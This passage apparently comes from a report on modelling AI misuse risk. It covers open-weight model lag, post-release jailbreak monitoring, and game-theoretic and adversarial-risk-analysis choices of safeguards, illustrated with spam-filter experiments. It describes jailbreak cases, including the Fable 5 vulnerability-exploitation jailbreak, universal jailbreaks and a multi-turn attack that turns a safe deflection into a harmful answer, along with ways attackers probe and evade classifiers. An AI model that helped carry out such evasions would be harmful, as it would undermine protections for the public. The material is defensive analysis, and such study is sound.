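Let $p_{\text{alt}}(t)$ be an attacker's chance of success with the best alternative. An attacker who uses whichever tool works better has a chance of success after the release equal to the larger of $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{alt}}(t)$. Suppose a freely available model without effective safeguards gives the three groups of attackers in the example chances of 0.6, 3 and 7 per cent. The expected damage is then 260 a year even if the developer releases nothing. The developer's assistant, with its safeguards, adds nothing because every attacker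 does better with the alternative, but it would add 140 without them. The safeguards are therefore still worthwhile, but making them stricter would burden honest users without reducing the harm.

Anthropic made an argument of this kind in June 2026. The US government had restricted access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added very little to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can check the claim by running the other models.

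The alternatives that matter most are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers have no more control over downloaded copies than over stolen ones. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models is therefore a rough measure of how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a new capability from attackers.

Recent estimates mostly put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index of general capability and found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. For cyberattacks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six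 to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from tests of separate skills. The seven-month figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks, a smaller set of tests to which the institute gives less weight. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

The lag may be longer for the most dangerous capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards didn't block requests to develop exploits, so attackers could still use the capabilities it had.

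A novice may also be unable to run the best open model. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report in which the general lag was about 4.4 months, but only for models running on a hosting company's computers. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up has at least 64 specialised chips, which is far beyond a budget of $30,000. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower than the top model on the index Mozilla used. A novice could pay a company to run the larger model, but the company could then monitor how he used it.

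None of these figures covers biological or chemical weapons, and UK AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. A developer worried about those weapons would have to test the open models herself and repeat the tests, because an alternative too weak to matter at release may be good enough half a year later.

Comparing each model with its rivals can also hide harm that developers cause together. If two companies released equally capable assistants without safeguards, each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing. Yet in the worked example, the two releases together would raise the expected damage from 100 to 400.

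### When safeguards fail after release

Red-team results go out of date because, after release, far more people look for jailbreaks than any developer could hire, and some publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing for as long as the model is in use. The testers search the internet and black markets for new methods, as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, to restrict access.

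The paper describes the one-month limit as arbitrary and tests it with a simulation. Attempts start at random times, and on a chosen date a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers who are partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected assistant. With the paper's example settings, the yearly risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves the developer enough time.

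The delay depends heavily on how far below the threshold the developer starts. In the worked example, with straight lines between the points on the unprotected curve, suppose a universal jailbreak appears when an attacker has spent eight of his 12 weeks working against the safeguards. He has made four weeks' worth of unprotected progress by then. Four more weeks at full speed bring him to the equivalent of eight, and raise his chance of success to 3 per cent instead of 2. Across all attackers, the added risk rises from 88 to about 160 in those four weeks. The developer would have more than seven weeks before the risk crossed a threshold of 200, but less than one week if the threshold were 100.

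The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. News of a working jailbreak could plausibly attract new attackers, and the risk would then rise faster. The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix appears to overstate the risk after the jailbreak, because it adds an attacker's earlier progress to a figure that already includes it. For the attacker in the last paragraph, it would give 4 per cent instead of 3. The code behind the published graph may not contain this error.

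The Fable 5 case gives some idea of how fast a developer can respond. The government issued its order on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it couldn't check their nationality. By 30 June it had trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. That is within the one-month limit, but the jailbreak was narrow, and Anthropic had a report describing it. A universal jailbreak that criminals kept to themselves would take longer to find and probably longer to fix. The new classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

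### Forecasting persistence and bounding skill

Clymer and colleagues combine two approaches to modelling an unknown attacker, prediction and worst-case assumptions. They forecast how long attackers will persist, with some giving up after a month and a few continuing for half a year. For skill at evading safeguards, they use an upper bound instead. The developer hires testers who are better at it than the average novice and assumes that every novice does as well as the testers.

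The split has practical reasons. A developer can hire people who are more skilled than a novice, but she can't pay them to be as determined as someone who wants to commit mass murder. Persistence also has no obvious upper limit, and if she assumed that every attacker would work for ten years, almost any safeguard would appear to fail.

The result is sensitive to both choices. If 40 per cent of the attackers in the example spend 26 weeks and only 30 per cent spend 4 weeks, the risk added by the protected assistant rises from 88 to 132, although the safeguards haven't changed. If the original shares hold but real novices are less skilled than the testers, so that safeguards triple the time they need instead of doubling it, the added risk is only about 10, using the same straight-line readings of the curve. A developer with a threshold of 50 that relied on the testers' estimate of 88 would then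 hold back a model that was safe enough to release. The paper warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

The forecast of persistence is the harder of the two to check. The developer can compare the jailbreaks her testers find with those that appear in public, and hire better testers if the public does better. To check $f(t)$, she would need to know how long would-be attackers work before they give up, and those who give up rarely leave a record. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert surveys to estimate $f(t)$, and describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

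The attackers in this model also make very few decisions. Each has a fixed amount of time to invest, and the safeguards use up some of it. None of them gives up for fear of arrest or persists because he has heard that the safeguards are weak. To represent those responses, a developer has to model what attackers want and let them choose.

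## Games in which the developer knows what the attacker wants

An attacker who can choose will weigh what he stands to gain against the effort required. A developer who knows both can predict what he will do. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one side (the leader) commits to a choice first, and the other (the follower) observes it and responds. Releasing a model resembles such a game because the developer puts her filters, monitoring and account rules in place before attackers try them out.

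*Vulnerability and Defence* (2025) lists three features of the basic game: the players move in turn, each player knows all earlier moves before choosing, and the payoffs are common knowledge. A public AI service fits this description only partly, because attackers can probe its safeguards but can't inspect them, and they are unlikely to reveal their payoffs. It is still useful to start by assuming all three features.

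### Light, medium and strict safeguards

Suppose a developer can choose between three levels of safeguards, and a successful attack does 100 units of harm. All the figures are invented.

| Safeguards | Cost to honest users | Chance that an attack succeeds | Attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Strict | 15 | 0.05 | 12 |

The developer solves the game backwards. She starts with the attacker, who moves last, and works out what he would do under each level of safeguards. If success is worth a prize $v$ to him, he attacks when the chance of success times the prize exceeds the effort, $p_d v>e_d$. Her expected loss from choosing level $d$ is then

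$$L(d)=c_d+100\,p_d\,\mathbf{1}[p_d v>e_d]$$

where $c_d$ is the cost to honest users and the last factor is 1 if he attacks and 0 if he stays away. She picks the level with the smallest loss.

| Safeguards | His gain from attacking, prize 20 | Her loss, prize 20 | His gain from attacking, prize 50 | Her loss, prize 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 60 | 28 | 60 |
| Medium | −2 | **4** | 4 | 24 |
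| Strict | −11 | 15 | −9.5 | **15** |

Medium safeguards are best against an attacker with a prize of 20, because they already deter him and strict ones would impose a further loss of 11 on honest users without preventing anything. If the prize is 50, medium safeguards no longer deter him, and the developer does better with strict ones, losing 15 instead of 24.

Medium safeguards deter the first attacker only because they make him work harder. If they cut his chance of success to 0.2 but left his effort at 2, he would gain 2 by attacking, and the developer would lose 24 instead of 4.

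Dividing effort by the chance of success gives the largest prize that each level can deter, which is about 3.3 for light safeguards, 30 for medium and 240 for strict. An attacker whose prize is exactly 30 expects to gain nothing and lose nothing by attacking medium safeguards. The usual convention, which *Beyond Best Response* (2026) calls a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, is that he then chooses whichever option is better for the defender. Real attackers make mistakes, so a developer would be unwise to rely on such a thin margin.

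### What commitment is worth

The developer benefits from moving first. If she and the attacker with a prize of 20 chose at the same time, both would have to randomise in equilibrium, as with the less committed attacker in the earlier filter example. She would use light safeguards one time in six and medium ones otherwise, and he would attack one time in ten. Her expected loss would be 6, compared with 4 if she commits to medium safeguards and he can see that she has.

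To get this benefit, she has to keep the safeguards in place even when nobody seems to be attacking. After a quiet month under medium safeguards, she may be tempted to loosen them, although they may be the reason it was quiet. Developers also change their safeguards after release, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier for Fable 5 within weeks. The leader's commitment therefore lasts only until the next update, and an attacker who expects looser safeguards can wait.

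A leader can also commit to choosing its action at random, with fixed probabilities. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026), which applies Stackelberg security games to AI oversight, describes defenders who randomise which targets they protect and an attacker who knows the probabilities when he chooses a target. In the example with a prize of 50, the developer could assign each account medium safeguards with probability 0.7 and strict ones with probability 0.3. An attacker who had to commit his effort before knowing which he faced would expect to lose 0.05, so he would stay away. The developer's loss would be 7.3, less than half its loss with strict safeguards for everyone.

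But if the attacker could easily find out which safeguards his account had, he would attack only the accounts with medium safeguards, and the developer's expected loss would be 21.3. This case seems more realistic for a public AI service, where anyone can send a few test requests.

An AI developer can commit to a head start for defenders as well as to a level of strictness. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a laboratory the leader and lets it choose how long software defenders have a new model before everyone else gets it. Defenders then race to patch flaws while attackers race to exploit them. The paper solves the race backwards from its last round for each possible head start, then picks the one that is best for the laboratory after accounting for the drawbacks of delay. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start was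 about 168 days, which lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 per round under immediate public release to 0.27.

The figure of 168 days is much less certain than the method. Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how fast each side works with a given model, so they had GPT-5.1 estimate the rates from benchmark results in the role of five kinds of security expert. They also had to choose the cost of delay, and the best head start gets shorter as that cost rises.

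### From spam filters to prediction games

Researchers modelled spam filtering as a game of this kind long before chatbots had safeguards. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between the owner of a spam filter and a spammer. The owner chooses which features of a message to examine and how to separate spam from legitimate mail, while the spammer chooses how to alter his messages. Each knows what the other stands to gain and lose, and the spammer also knows how the filter works.

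The paper follows three moves:

1. The owner trains an ordinary filter as if nobody would tamper with the messages.
2. The spammer finds the cheapest alteration that would get each blocked message through, and makes it if it costs less than he gains from delivery. He assumes that the owner doesn't know about him.
3. The owner, who can reproduce the spammer's calculation, asks which spam messages he could have turned into the one she has received. She then corrects her estimate of the chance that it is spam.

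Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any tampering and all 481 after a simulated spammer added words to them. The corrected filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, but the simulated spammer did exactly what the filter's owner had predicted. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the corrected one missed 164.

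The spammer in this game is a poor follower because he never expects the owner's last move. Dalvi and colleagues also tried letting both sides keep adapting, and in one setting neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words that the spammer added in one round looked suspicious in the next, so he dropped them, and then they looked innocent again. Dalvi and colleagues did not try to compute an equilibrium for the general game, because there are far too many possible strategies and because an equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they considered highly unrealistic.

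Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, modeled the two sides as choosing simultaneously and found conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) argued that a spam filter's owner can safely rely on this equilibrium only if the spammer also plays it and knows nothing about the filter. The second condition fails if the spammer can send the filter test messages.

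The 2011 paper therefore makes the owner the leader. She chooses the filter's settings, $w$, and the sender sees them and changes his messages to minimise his own costs. These include the cost of having mail blocked and the cost of departing from what he originally wanted to write. The owner knows his cost function, so she can predict his reply and choose

$$w^*\in\arg\min_w\ \max_{D'\in B(w)}\ \theta(w,D')$$

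where $B(w)$ is the set of altered messages that are best for the sender given $w$, and $\theta$ is the owner's cost. If several replies are equally good for the sender, she assumes he picks the worst one for her, which is more cautious than the convention in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

Problems with one optimisation nested inside another are hard to solve, even when every formula is linear. Brückner and Scheffer restricted the sender's costs to forms that let them write his best reply as an equation and substitute it into the owner's problem. Standard software can then find a solution, though it may be only locally optimal. Their approach also drops the assumption that the sender wants to hurt the owner. A fraudster wants money, and a filter designed as if he wanted to do as much damage as possible can be needlessly strict.

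The filters were trained on small samples of old email from four collections and tested on later mail. The most successful Stackelberg filter did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. It did better than the 2009 equilibrium filter in 16 comparisons and worse in 14, so the evidence for moving first instead of simultaneously is weak. The later spam came from real spammers, an advantage over the 2004 experiment, but those spammers had never encountered these filters. The results suggest that the model predicted roughly how spam would change, but they don't show how well the filters would do against someone trying to beat them.

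### A sequential game of jailbreaking

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, apply the idea to conversations with a language model. The defender leads each round by accepting the attacker's message, refusing it or redirecting the conversation, and the attacker sees the reply before writing the next message. The conversation ends safely, in a block or in a jailbreak. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and any other outcome is worth 0 to both. Both players see the whole conversation and know the payoffs.

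The value of each reply depends on what the attacker can do next, so Han and Zhu define the solution backwards from the final round. In their example, a defender deflects a harmful request by offering a safer tip. This avoids an immediate jailbreak, but the attacker can use the tip in a follow-up question that gets him the harmful answer. A filter that evaluated each reply alone would not detect this danger.

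Under these payoffs, the defender loses nothing by refusing, so she can guarantee herself 0, her best possible result, by refusing every message. A developer therefore can't use the game to decide how strict to be unless she adds a penalty for turning away honest users, like the one in the table of light, medium and strict safeguards.

Han and Zhu prove no theorems. They define an equilibrium for the whole game but acknowledge that nobody can compute it, because the number of possible messages is unbounded. They instead propose a "local" equilibrium, in which variations on a blocked message succeed on average no more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. A low average does not stop an attacker who responds optimally. If one variation in a hundred works, the average is only 0.01, but the attacker will choose the one that works.

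The proposed defence, called the Purple Agent, simulates how an attacker might continue a conversation, stores the messages that would succeed, and blocks anything similar. In tests on DeepSeek-V3 with 200 attempts per run, it reduced the average number of jailbreaks from 79 to about 39 against the stronger of two simulated attackers. Across four models with 100 attempts, the reduction ranged from about 20 per cent on Llama 3.1 to 62 per cent on DeepSeek-V3.

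The defence thus helps against this attacker, though he searches for jailbreaks in much the same way as the attacker it models. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that honest users would hardly notice the defence, but they report no test on honest users' messages.

### Private types and a shared prior

In all these games, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. In the Bayesian games Harsanyi introduced in 1967 and 1968, the defender knows only the prior from which the attacker's type is drawn. Each player estimates the other's type from the prior and their own observations. In equilibrium, every type of each player makes the best choice given these estimates. Harsanyi could therefore treat ignorance about an opponent as uncertainty about a random draw, which ordinary probability can handle.

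The requirement of a shared prior matters when the developer hides part of her defence. An attacker who has seen the whole defence needs to know only his own prize, his effort and his chance of success, so the requirement hardly matters for him.

Suppose medium safeguards are in place, the attacker's prize is 50, and being caught would cost him 20. The developer may or may not have monitoring that catches half of all attackers, and he can't tell which. If he gives the monitoring a probability of $\pi$, his expected gain from attacking is

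$$4-10\pi$$

With a shared prior of 0.5, the attacker expects to lose 1 by attacking, so he stays away and the developer loses 4. If he instead thinks the probability is 0.2, he expects to gain 2 and attacks. A developer without the monitoring would then lose 24, and her only mistake would be assuming that he shared her prior.

*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) found only one attempt in its field to relax the common knowledge assumption with a Bayesian game, and that attempt dealt with predicting numbers rather than sorting messages.

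### The common-knowledge objection

Rios Insua and colleagues' doubts about common knowledge apply to nearly all the game-theoretic work based on Dalvi and colleagues' model. Dalvi and colleagues themselves thought the common-knowledge assumption was unlikely to hold in practice, but they expected each side to be able to make a rough guess about the other. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek challenged another part of the assumption, that the adversary knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how an adversary could learn enough about the classifier to evade it.

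The objection is serious for anyone who wants a game to predict exactly what an attacker will do. But a developer who only wants to know which safeguards would deter him needs much less information. In the table, medium safeguards deter every attacker whose prize is below 30, so she doesn't need to know whether the prize is 12 or 25. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about her costs. Common knowledge is unnecessary because he responds to safeguards he can see rather than to a prediction of what she will choose.

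A more detailed model leads to a similar result. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a developer who can spend money on finding flaws before attackers do and on repairing them faster after an attack. She finds flaws at a rate $m$ and repairs exploited ones at a rate $\mu$. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to put into searching. Each unit of effort costs him $c_A$ and adds $r$ to the rate at which he finds the flaw, which earns him $v$ per day until she repairs it. His first small amount of effort gives him a chance of about $r/m$ per unit of being first, and being first is worth $v/\mu$. Searching therefore isn't worth his while if

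$$m\mu\ \ge\ \frac{vr}{c_A}$$

Suppose the right-hand side is 1, and the developer takes two days on average to find a flaw and one day to repair it. The product of her daily rates is 0.5, so the attacker searches, and in 29 per cent of cases he gets in first. If she doubled either rate, he would give up. She needs only an upper limit on the right-hand side. If she estimates it at 1 and the product of her rates is 4, she still deters him when the true value is up to four times her estimate.

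Majumdar and Chavan also show that deterrence may cost more than it is worth. With the repair rate fixed, and supposing her existing defences don't already deter the attacker, the developer should pay for full deterrence only if raising $m$ by one unit costs no more than

$$\frac{L c_A}{2vr}$$

where $L$ is her loss for each day that an attacker can exploit the flaw. If the attacker's prize doubles, the most she should pay per unit is halved. Above that price, she should buy less protection, or none, and accept some attacks.

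The reply to the objection still assumes that the attacker has a roughly accurate view of the safeguards. He can test a filter, but he can't easily observe how fast a developer finds and repairs flaws, except from how long earlier jailbreaks lasted. An attacker with a prize of 20 who believes that medium safeguards fail half the time expects to gain 4 and attacks, although his real chance of success is only 0.2. The developer then loses 24 instead of the 4 she planned on. She also has to know whether the prize is above or below 30, because the game has different solutions for a prize of 20 and a prize of 50.

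## Adversarial risk analysis: predicting an attacker whose aims are uncertain

A developer who doesn't know whether an attacker's prize is 20 or 50 may still think one is more likely. In adversarial risk analysis (ARA), she expresses that view as probabilities, uses them to forecast what the attacker will do under each set of safeguards, and chooses the safeguards that give her the highest expected utility.

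### Origins

Kadane and Larkey set out the underlying idea in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), arguing that a player should assign probabilities to an opponent's possible moves and then maximise her own expected utility. Howard Raiffa took a similar approach in a book on negotiation published the same year. Harsanyi, who had introduced Bayesian games in the 1960s, wrote a critical comment on Kadane and Larkey's paper. Banks, Gallego and colleagues describe these proposals as non-constructive in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020). Kadane, Larkey and Raiffa explained how to use probabilities about an opponent, but they had no formal method for working them out.

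*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) supplied a method, adversarial risk analysis (ARA), for predicting an attacker whose aims are uncertain. Most of the work came out of a research programme on risk at SAMSI, an American institute for statistics and applied mathematics, and the main intended applications were counterterrorism and corporate competition. Banks later co-wrote a study that used ARA to choose a route through a network where an opponent lays ambushes, which could apply to military convoys. Rios Insua and Rios co-wrote one on how a shipowner could manage the risk from Somali pirates.

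Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in their slides *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call the approach asymmetric because the analyst recommends what the defender should do but only describes what the attacker is likely to do. Game theorists usually treat both sides alike, and their equilibria aren't advice for either one.

### The procedure

Suppose that the attacker sees the safeguards before he acts. The developer then proceeds as follows:

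1. She puts a probability distribution on the attacker's utilities and on his beliefs about whether an attack will succeed.
2. She draws one set of utilities, $u_A^k$, and one set of beliefs, $p_A^k$, from this distribution. Each draw describes one attacker who might exist.
3. For each level of safeguards $d$, she solves that attacker's problem and notes his best action:

$$a_k^*(d)=\arg\max_a \sum_\theta u_A^k(a,\theta)\,p_A^k(\theta\mid d,a)$$

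4. She repeats this for $K$ draws and counts how often each action comes out best, which gives her forecast:

$$\hat p_D(a\mid d)=\frac{\#\{k: a_k^*(d)=a\}}{K}$$

5. She chooses the safeguards with the highest expected utility under the forecast:

$$d^*=\arg\max_d \sum_a \psi_D(d,a)\,\hat p_D(a\mid d)$$

Here $\theta$ is the outcome and $\psi_D$ is the developer's expected utility, as before. The attacker knows what he wants and picks his best action, so the probabilities measure only what the developer doesn't know about him.

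The procedure also works for attackers who don't maximise expected utility. Banks and colleagues use "concept uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about how an opponent makes decisions. The developer can assign probabilities to different kinds of attacker, such as one who calculates carefully and one who acts out of habit, and forecast each one's behaviour with a different rule.

### The three levels of safeguards again

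In the earlier example, medium safeguards deter every attacker whose prize is below 30, and strict ones raise that threshold to 240. Suppose the developer thinks the prize is 20 with probability 0.70, 50 with probability 0.25 and 400 with probability 0.05.

| Safeguards | Prizes that lead to an attack | Probability of attack | Expected loss, harm 100 | Expected loss, harm 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
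| Light | 20, 50, 400 | 1.00 | 60 | 600 |
| Medium | 50, 400 | 0.30 | **10** | 64 |
| Strict | 400 | 0.05 | 15.25 | **17.5** |

With medium safeguards, the developer loses 4 through the burden on honest users and an expected 6 through attacks, because there is a 30 per cent chance of an attack, which succeeds one time in five and does 100 units of harm if it does. Strict safeguards cut the expected harm to 0.25 but raise the burden on honest users to 15, so medium safeguards are best. If a successful attack did more than about 191 units of harm, strict safeguards would be best, even if the developer's view of the attacker stayed the same.

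She would have made a mistake by planning against an average attacker. The average prize is 46.5, and an attacker with that prize would attack medium safeguards but not strict ones. At a harm of 100, she would have chosen strict safeguards, with an expected loss of 15.25 instead of 10.

With only three types, the developer can do the sums by hand, but simulation is useful when prizes, efforts and beliefs can all take many values. In a run of 1,000 draws, her estimate of the 30 per cent chance of attack would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points, changing the expected loss by only 0.3 at a harm of 100. Simulation is less reliable for rare attackers, because a type with a probability of one in a thousand fails to appear in about 37 per cent of such runs. If that type could cause a catastrophe, the developer should calculate its contribution separately.

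Attackers' beliefs enter in the same way as their prizes. The last section ended with an attacker who had a prize of 20 and wrongly believed that medium safeguards fail half the time. Suppose the developer gives probability $q$ to this mistake among attackers with that prize, and assumes that nobody misjudges the strict safeguards. At a harm of 100, her expected loss with medium safeguards rises to

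$$10+14q$$

Medium safeguards remain the better choice unless $q$ is above 0.375. She therefore only needs to judge whether more than 37.5% of these low-prize attackers are this overconfident, not exactly what attackers believe.

A Bayesian game would lead to the same safeguards. Banks and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same answer whenever the attacker sees the defender's choice before acting, provided that the defender uses the same probabilities in both. In this case, the advantage of ARA is that the developer can use her own probabilities and has a procedure for constructing them. When neither side sees the other's choice, the two methods can lead to different safeguards.

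### What he thinks she thinks

The forecast is harder when the developer hides part of her defence. In the earlier example of hidden monitoring that catches half of all attackers, an attacker with a prize of 50 expected to gain $4-10\pi$ by attacking medium safeguards, where $\pi$ was the probability he gave to the monitoring. A developer using ARA needs a distribution for $\pi$, but the attacker's estimate depends on what he thinks she would choose, which depends on what he thinks she expects from him. Rios and colleagues call this an infinite regress.

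One way to limit the regress is level-k reasoning, which the economists Stahl and Wilson developed in the 1990s. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent's reasoning. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is at level 0 and responds accordingly, a level-2 player assumes that the opponent is at level 1, and so on. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) describes the decision maker as trying to think one level deeper than her opponent.

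To see how much the level can matter, suppose that the monitoring costs the developer 3 and lets her undo the harm from any attacker it catches, although he keeps his prize. Her average loss from an attack on medium safeguards is then 10 with monitoring and 20 without it.

| Player | What the player expects | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, level 0 | Doesn't consider monitoring | Attacks |
| Developer, level 1 | An attack | Installs monitoring |
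| Attacker, level 2 | Monitoring | Stays away |
| Developer, level 3 | No attack | Saves the cost of monitoring |
| Attacker, level 4 | No monitoring | Attacks |

The pattern then repeats, so more thinking doesn't bring the developer closer to a right answer. She needs evidence about how many levels of reasoning attackers use. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. Those experiments didn't study criminals deciding whether to attack, but they give the developer a reason to focus on the first few rows.

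The defender can also assign probabilities to several levels. If the attacker is at level 0 with probability $w$ and otherwise at level 2, she loses $7+10w$ with monitoring and $4+20w$ without it, so monitoring is worthwhile if $w$ is above 0.3. Rios and colleagues give a similar example with two types of attacker. In their example, the defender thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the attacker is clever enough to analyse her problem, and she doesn't know how the other type would analyse it. After 1,000 simulated draws, one defence has an expected utility of 77 and the other 15.

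ARA analysts generally prefer not to fix the number of levels in advance. They add levels until they have no information about what one side thinks of the other, then use a non-informative distribution, which spreads probability evenly over the possibilities. In the monitoring example, the developer could stop immediately and treat every value of $\pi$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The attacker attacks if $\pi$ is below 0.4, so the developer forecasts an attack with probability 0.4. Her expected loss is 11 with monitoring and 12 without it, so she installs monitoring.

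However, an even spread implies that 60 per cent of these attackers are worried enough about monitoring to stay away, and the developer has no evidence for that. If she thought most attackers never considered monitoring, she would forecast more attacks and see more benefit in installing it.

### Tests on spam filters

Most of the experimental evidence for ARA in machine learning comes from filters and other classifiers. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) starts from Dalvi and colleagues' game between a spammer and a filter's owner, but drops the assumption that the owner knows the spammer's payoffs.

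As in that game, the owner considers every message $x$ that the spammer could have altered to produce the message $x'$ she receives. She now weights each one by her probability that he would have made that alteration. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she marks the message as spam when

$$p(+)\sum_{x} p(x\to x'\mid x,+)\,p(x\mid +)\;>\;p(-)\,p(x'\mid -)$$

where $+$ means spam and $-$ means legitimate mail. Under common knowledge, every weight $p(x\to x'\mid x,+)$ would be 0 or 1, because the owner would know exactly what the spammer does with each message. Under ARA, she estimates the weights by simulation, drawing the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs many times.

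The test used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. Each email was represented only by which of 54 words it contained. Naveiro and colleagues trained an ordinary filter on three quarters of the emails and had a simulated spammer attack the rest by adding at most one word to each spam message. They repeated this with 100 different splits of the data. The table combines their results with a figure for untouched mail from the 2020 review by Rios Insua and colleagues.

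| Filter | Test emails | Accuracy | Share of spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Untouched | 0.886 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| ARA | Attacked | 0.919 | 0.177 |

Adding a single word got half of the spam past the ordinary filter. The ARA filter was more accurate on the altered mail than the ordinary filter had been on untouched mail, and it blocked only 1.9 per cent of legitimate messages. Both papers give that rate as 68 per cent for the ordinary filter, but this must be a misprint, since the filter's accuracy on untouched mail would then be about 0.51. A rate of 6.8 per cent would fit the other figures.

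Nearly all of the ARA filter's advantage over the untouched case comes from blocking fewer legitimate messages. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the spammer loses little by adding a word compared with what he gains, so he rarely leaves spam unaltered. The filter therefore treats a message that looks like unaltered spam as less suspicious than an ordinary filter would. This was correct in the experiment, where the simulated spammer had a chance to alter every spam message. On a real service, many spammers might not alter their messages, and the filter could let them through.

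The experiment also favoured ARA because the filter's owner modelled the spammer almost exactly. His actual gains and costs were the averages of the distributions she used to represent them. For instance, he gained 5 from a delivered message, and she assumed an average gain of 5 with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

In further tests, Naveiro and colleagues changed the spammer's beliefs about how the filter would classify his messages. The ARA filter's accuracy stayed above 0.87. When the spammer's beliefs were close to what the owner expected, a filter based on common knowledge did about as well as the ARA filter and better than a version of it that exaggerated the uncertainty. The ARA filter did better when his beliefs were further from what the owner expected. The tests didn't change the spammer's gains or costs, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the owner is wrong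 about what the spammer wants.

When the spammer could add two words, a faster version of the ARA filter was also more accurate than the ordinary filter on three collections of email. Its accuracy was 0.904 compared with 0.724 on the original emails, 0.824 compared with 0.534 on the Enron collection, and 0.958 compared with 0.800 on Ling-Spam. The ordinary filter missed all the spam in the Enron and Ling-Spam collections, while the ARA filter missed 30.5 per cent of it in Enron and 5.7 per cent in Ling-Spam.

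Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, extended the method to more kinds of classifier and tested it on malware. The classifier sorted programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software using 76 features. Its accuracy was 0.68 on untouched programs and 0.52 when a simulated attacker could change one feature of each malicious program. The ARA version reached 0.66.

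The study also tested a cruder defence, which assumed that every program one feature away from the observed one was equally likely to be the original. Its accuracy was 0.52, the same as with no defence. The improvement therefore came from modelling which changes would benefit the attacker, and not just from allowing for tampering. However, the defender's distributions were again centred on the attacker's true values.

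### Where the probabilities come from

The obvious objection to ARA is that the developer has to guess what attackers want. There are no surveys of how much would-be bioterrorists value success, for example, and a forecast based on invented numbers may look more scientific than it is. Rios and colleagues say the estimates can come from data on past attacks, expert knowledge or, where both are lacking, non-informative distributions.

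ARA's supporters reply that the alternatives also depend on guesses. An analyst who solves an ordinary Stackelberg game must estimate the attacker's payoff and treat the estimate as exact. Banks and colleagues argue that ARA solutions tend to be more robust because they reflect the analyst's uncertainty about the attacker. This is a reasonable answer to someone who proposes a game with known payoffs, but it is less convincing to someone who would rather not forecast the attacker at all.

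Rough guesses are also sometimes good enough to identify the best choice. In the example with a harm of 100, the developer assumed that 30 per cent of attackers have prizes above 30. Medium safeguards remain best until the true figure reaches about 56 per cent, if the share with a prize of 400 stays at 5 per cent.

Past attacks are most useful for forecasting what kind of attack people will attempt. If the developer thinks attackers follow habits rather than respond to her safeguards, she can combine her prior view with the record:

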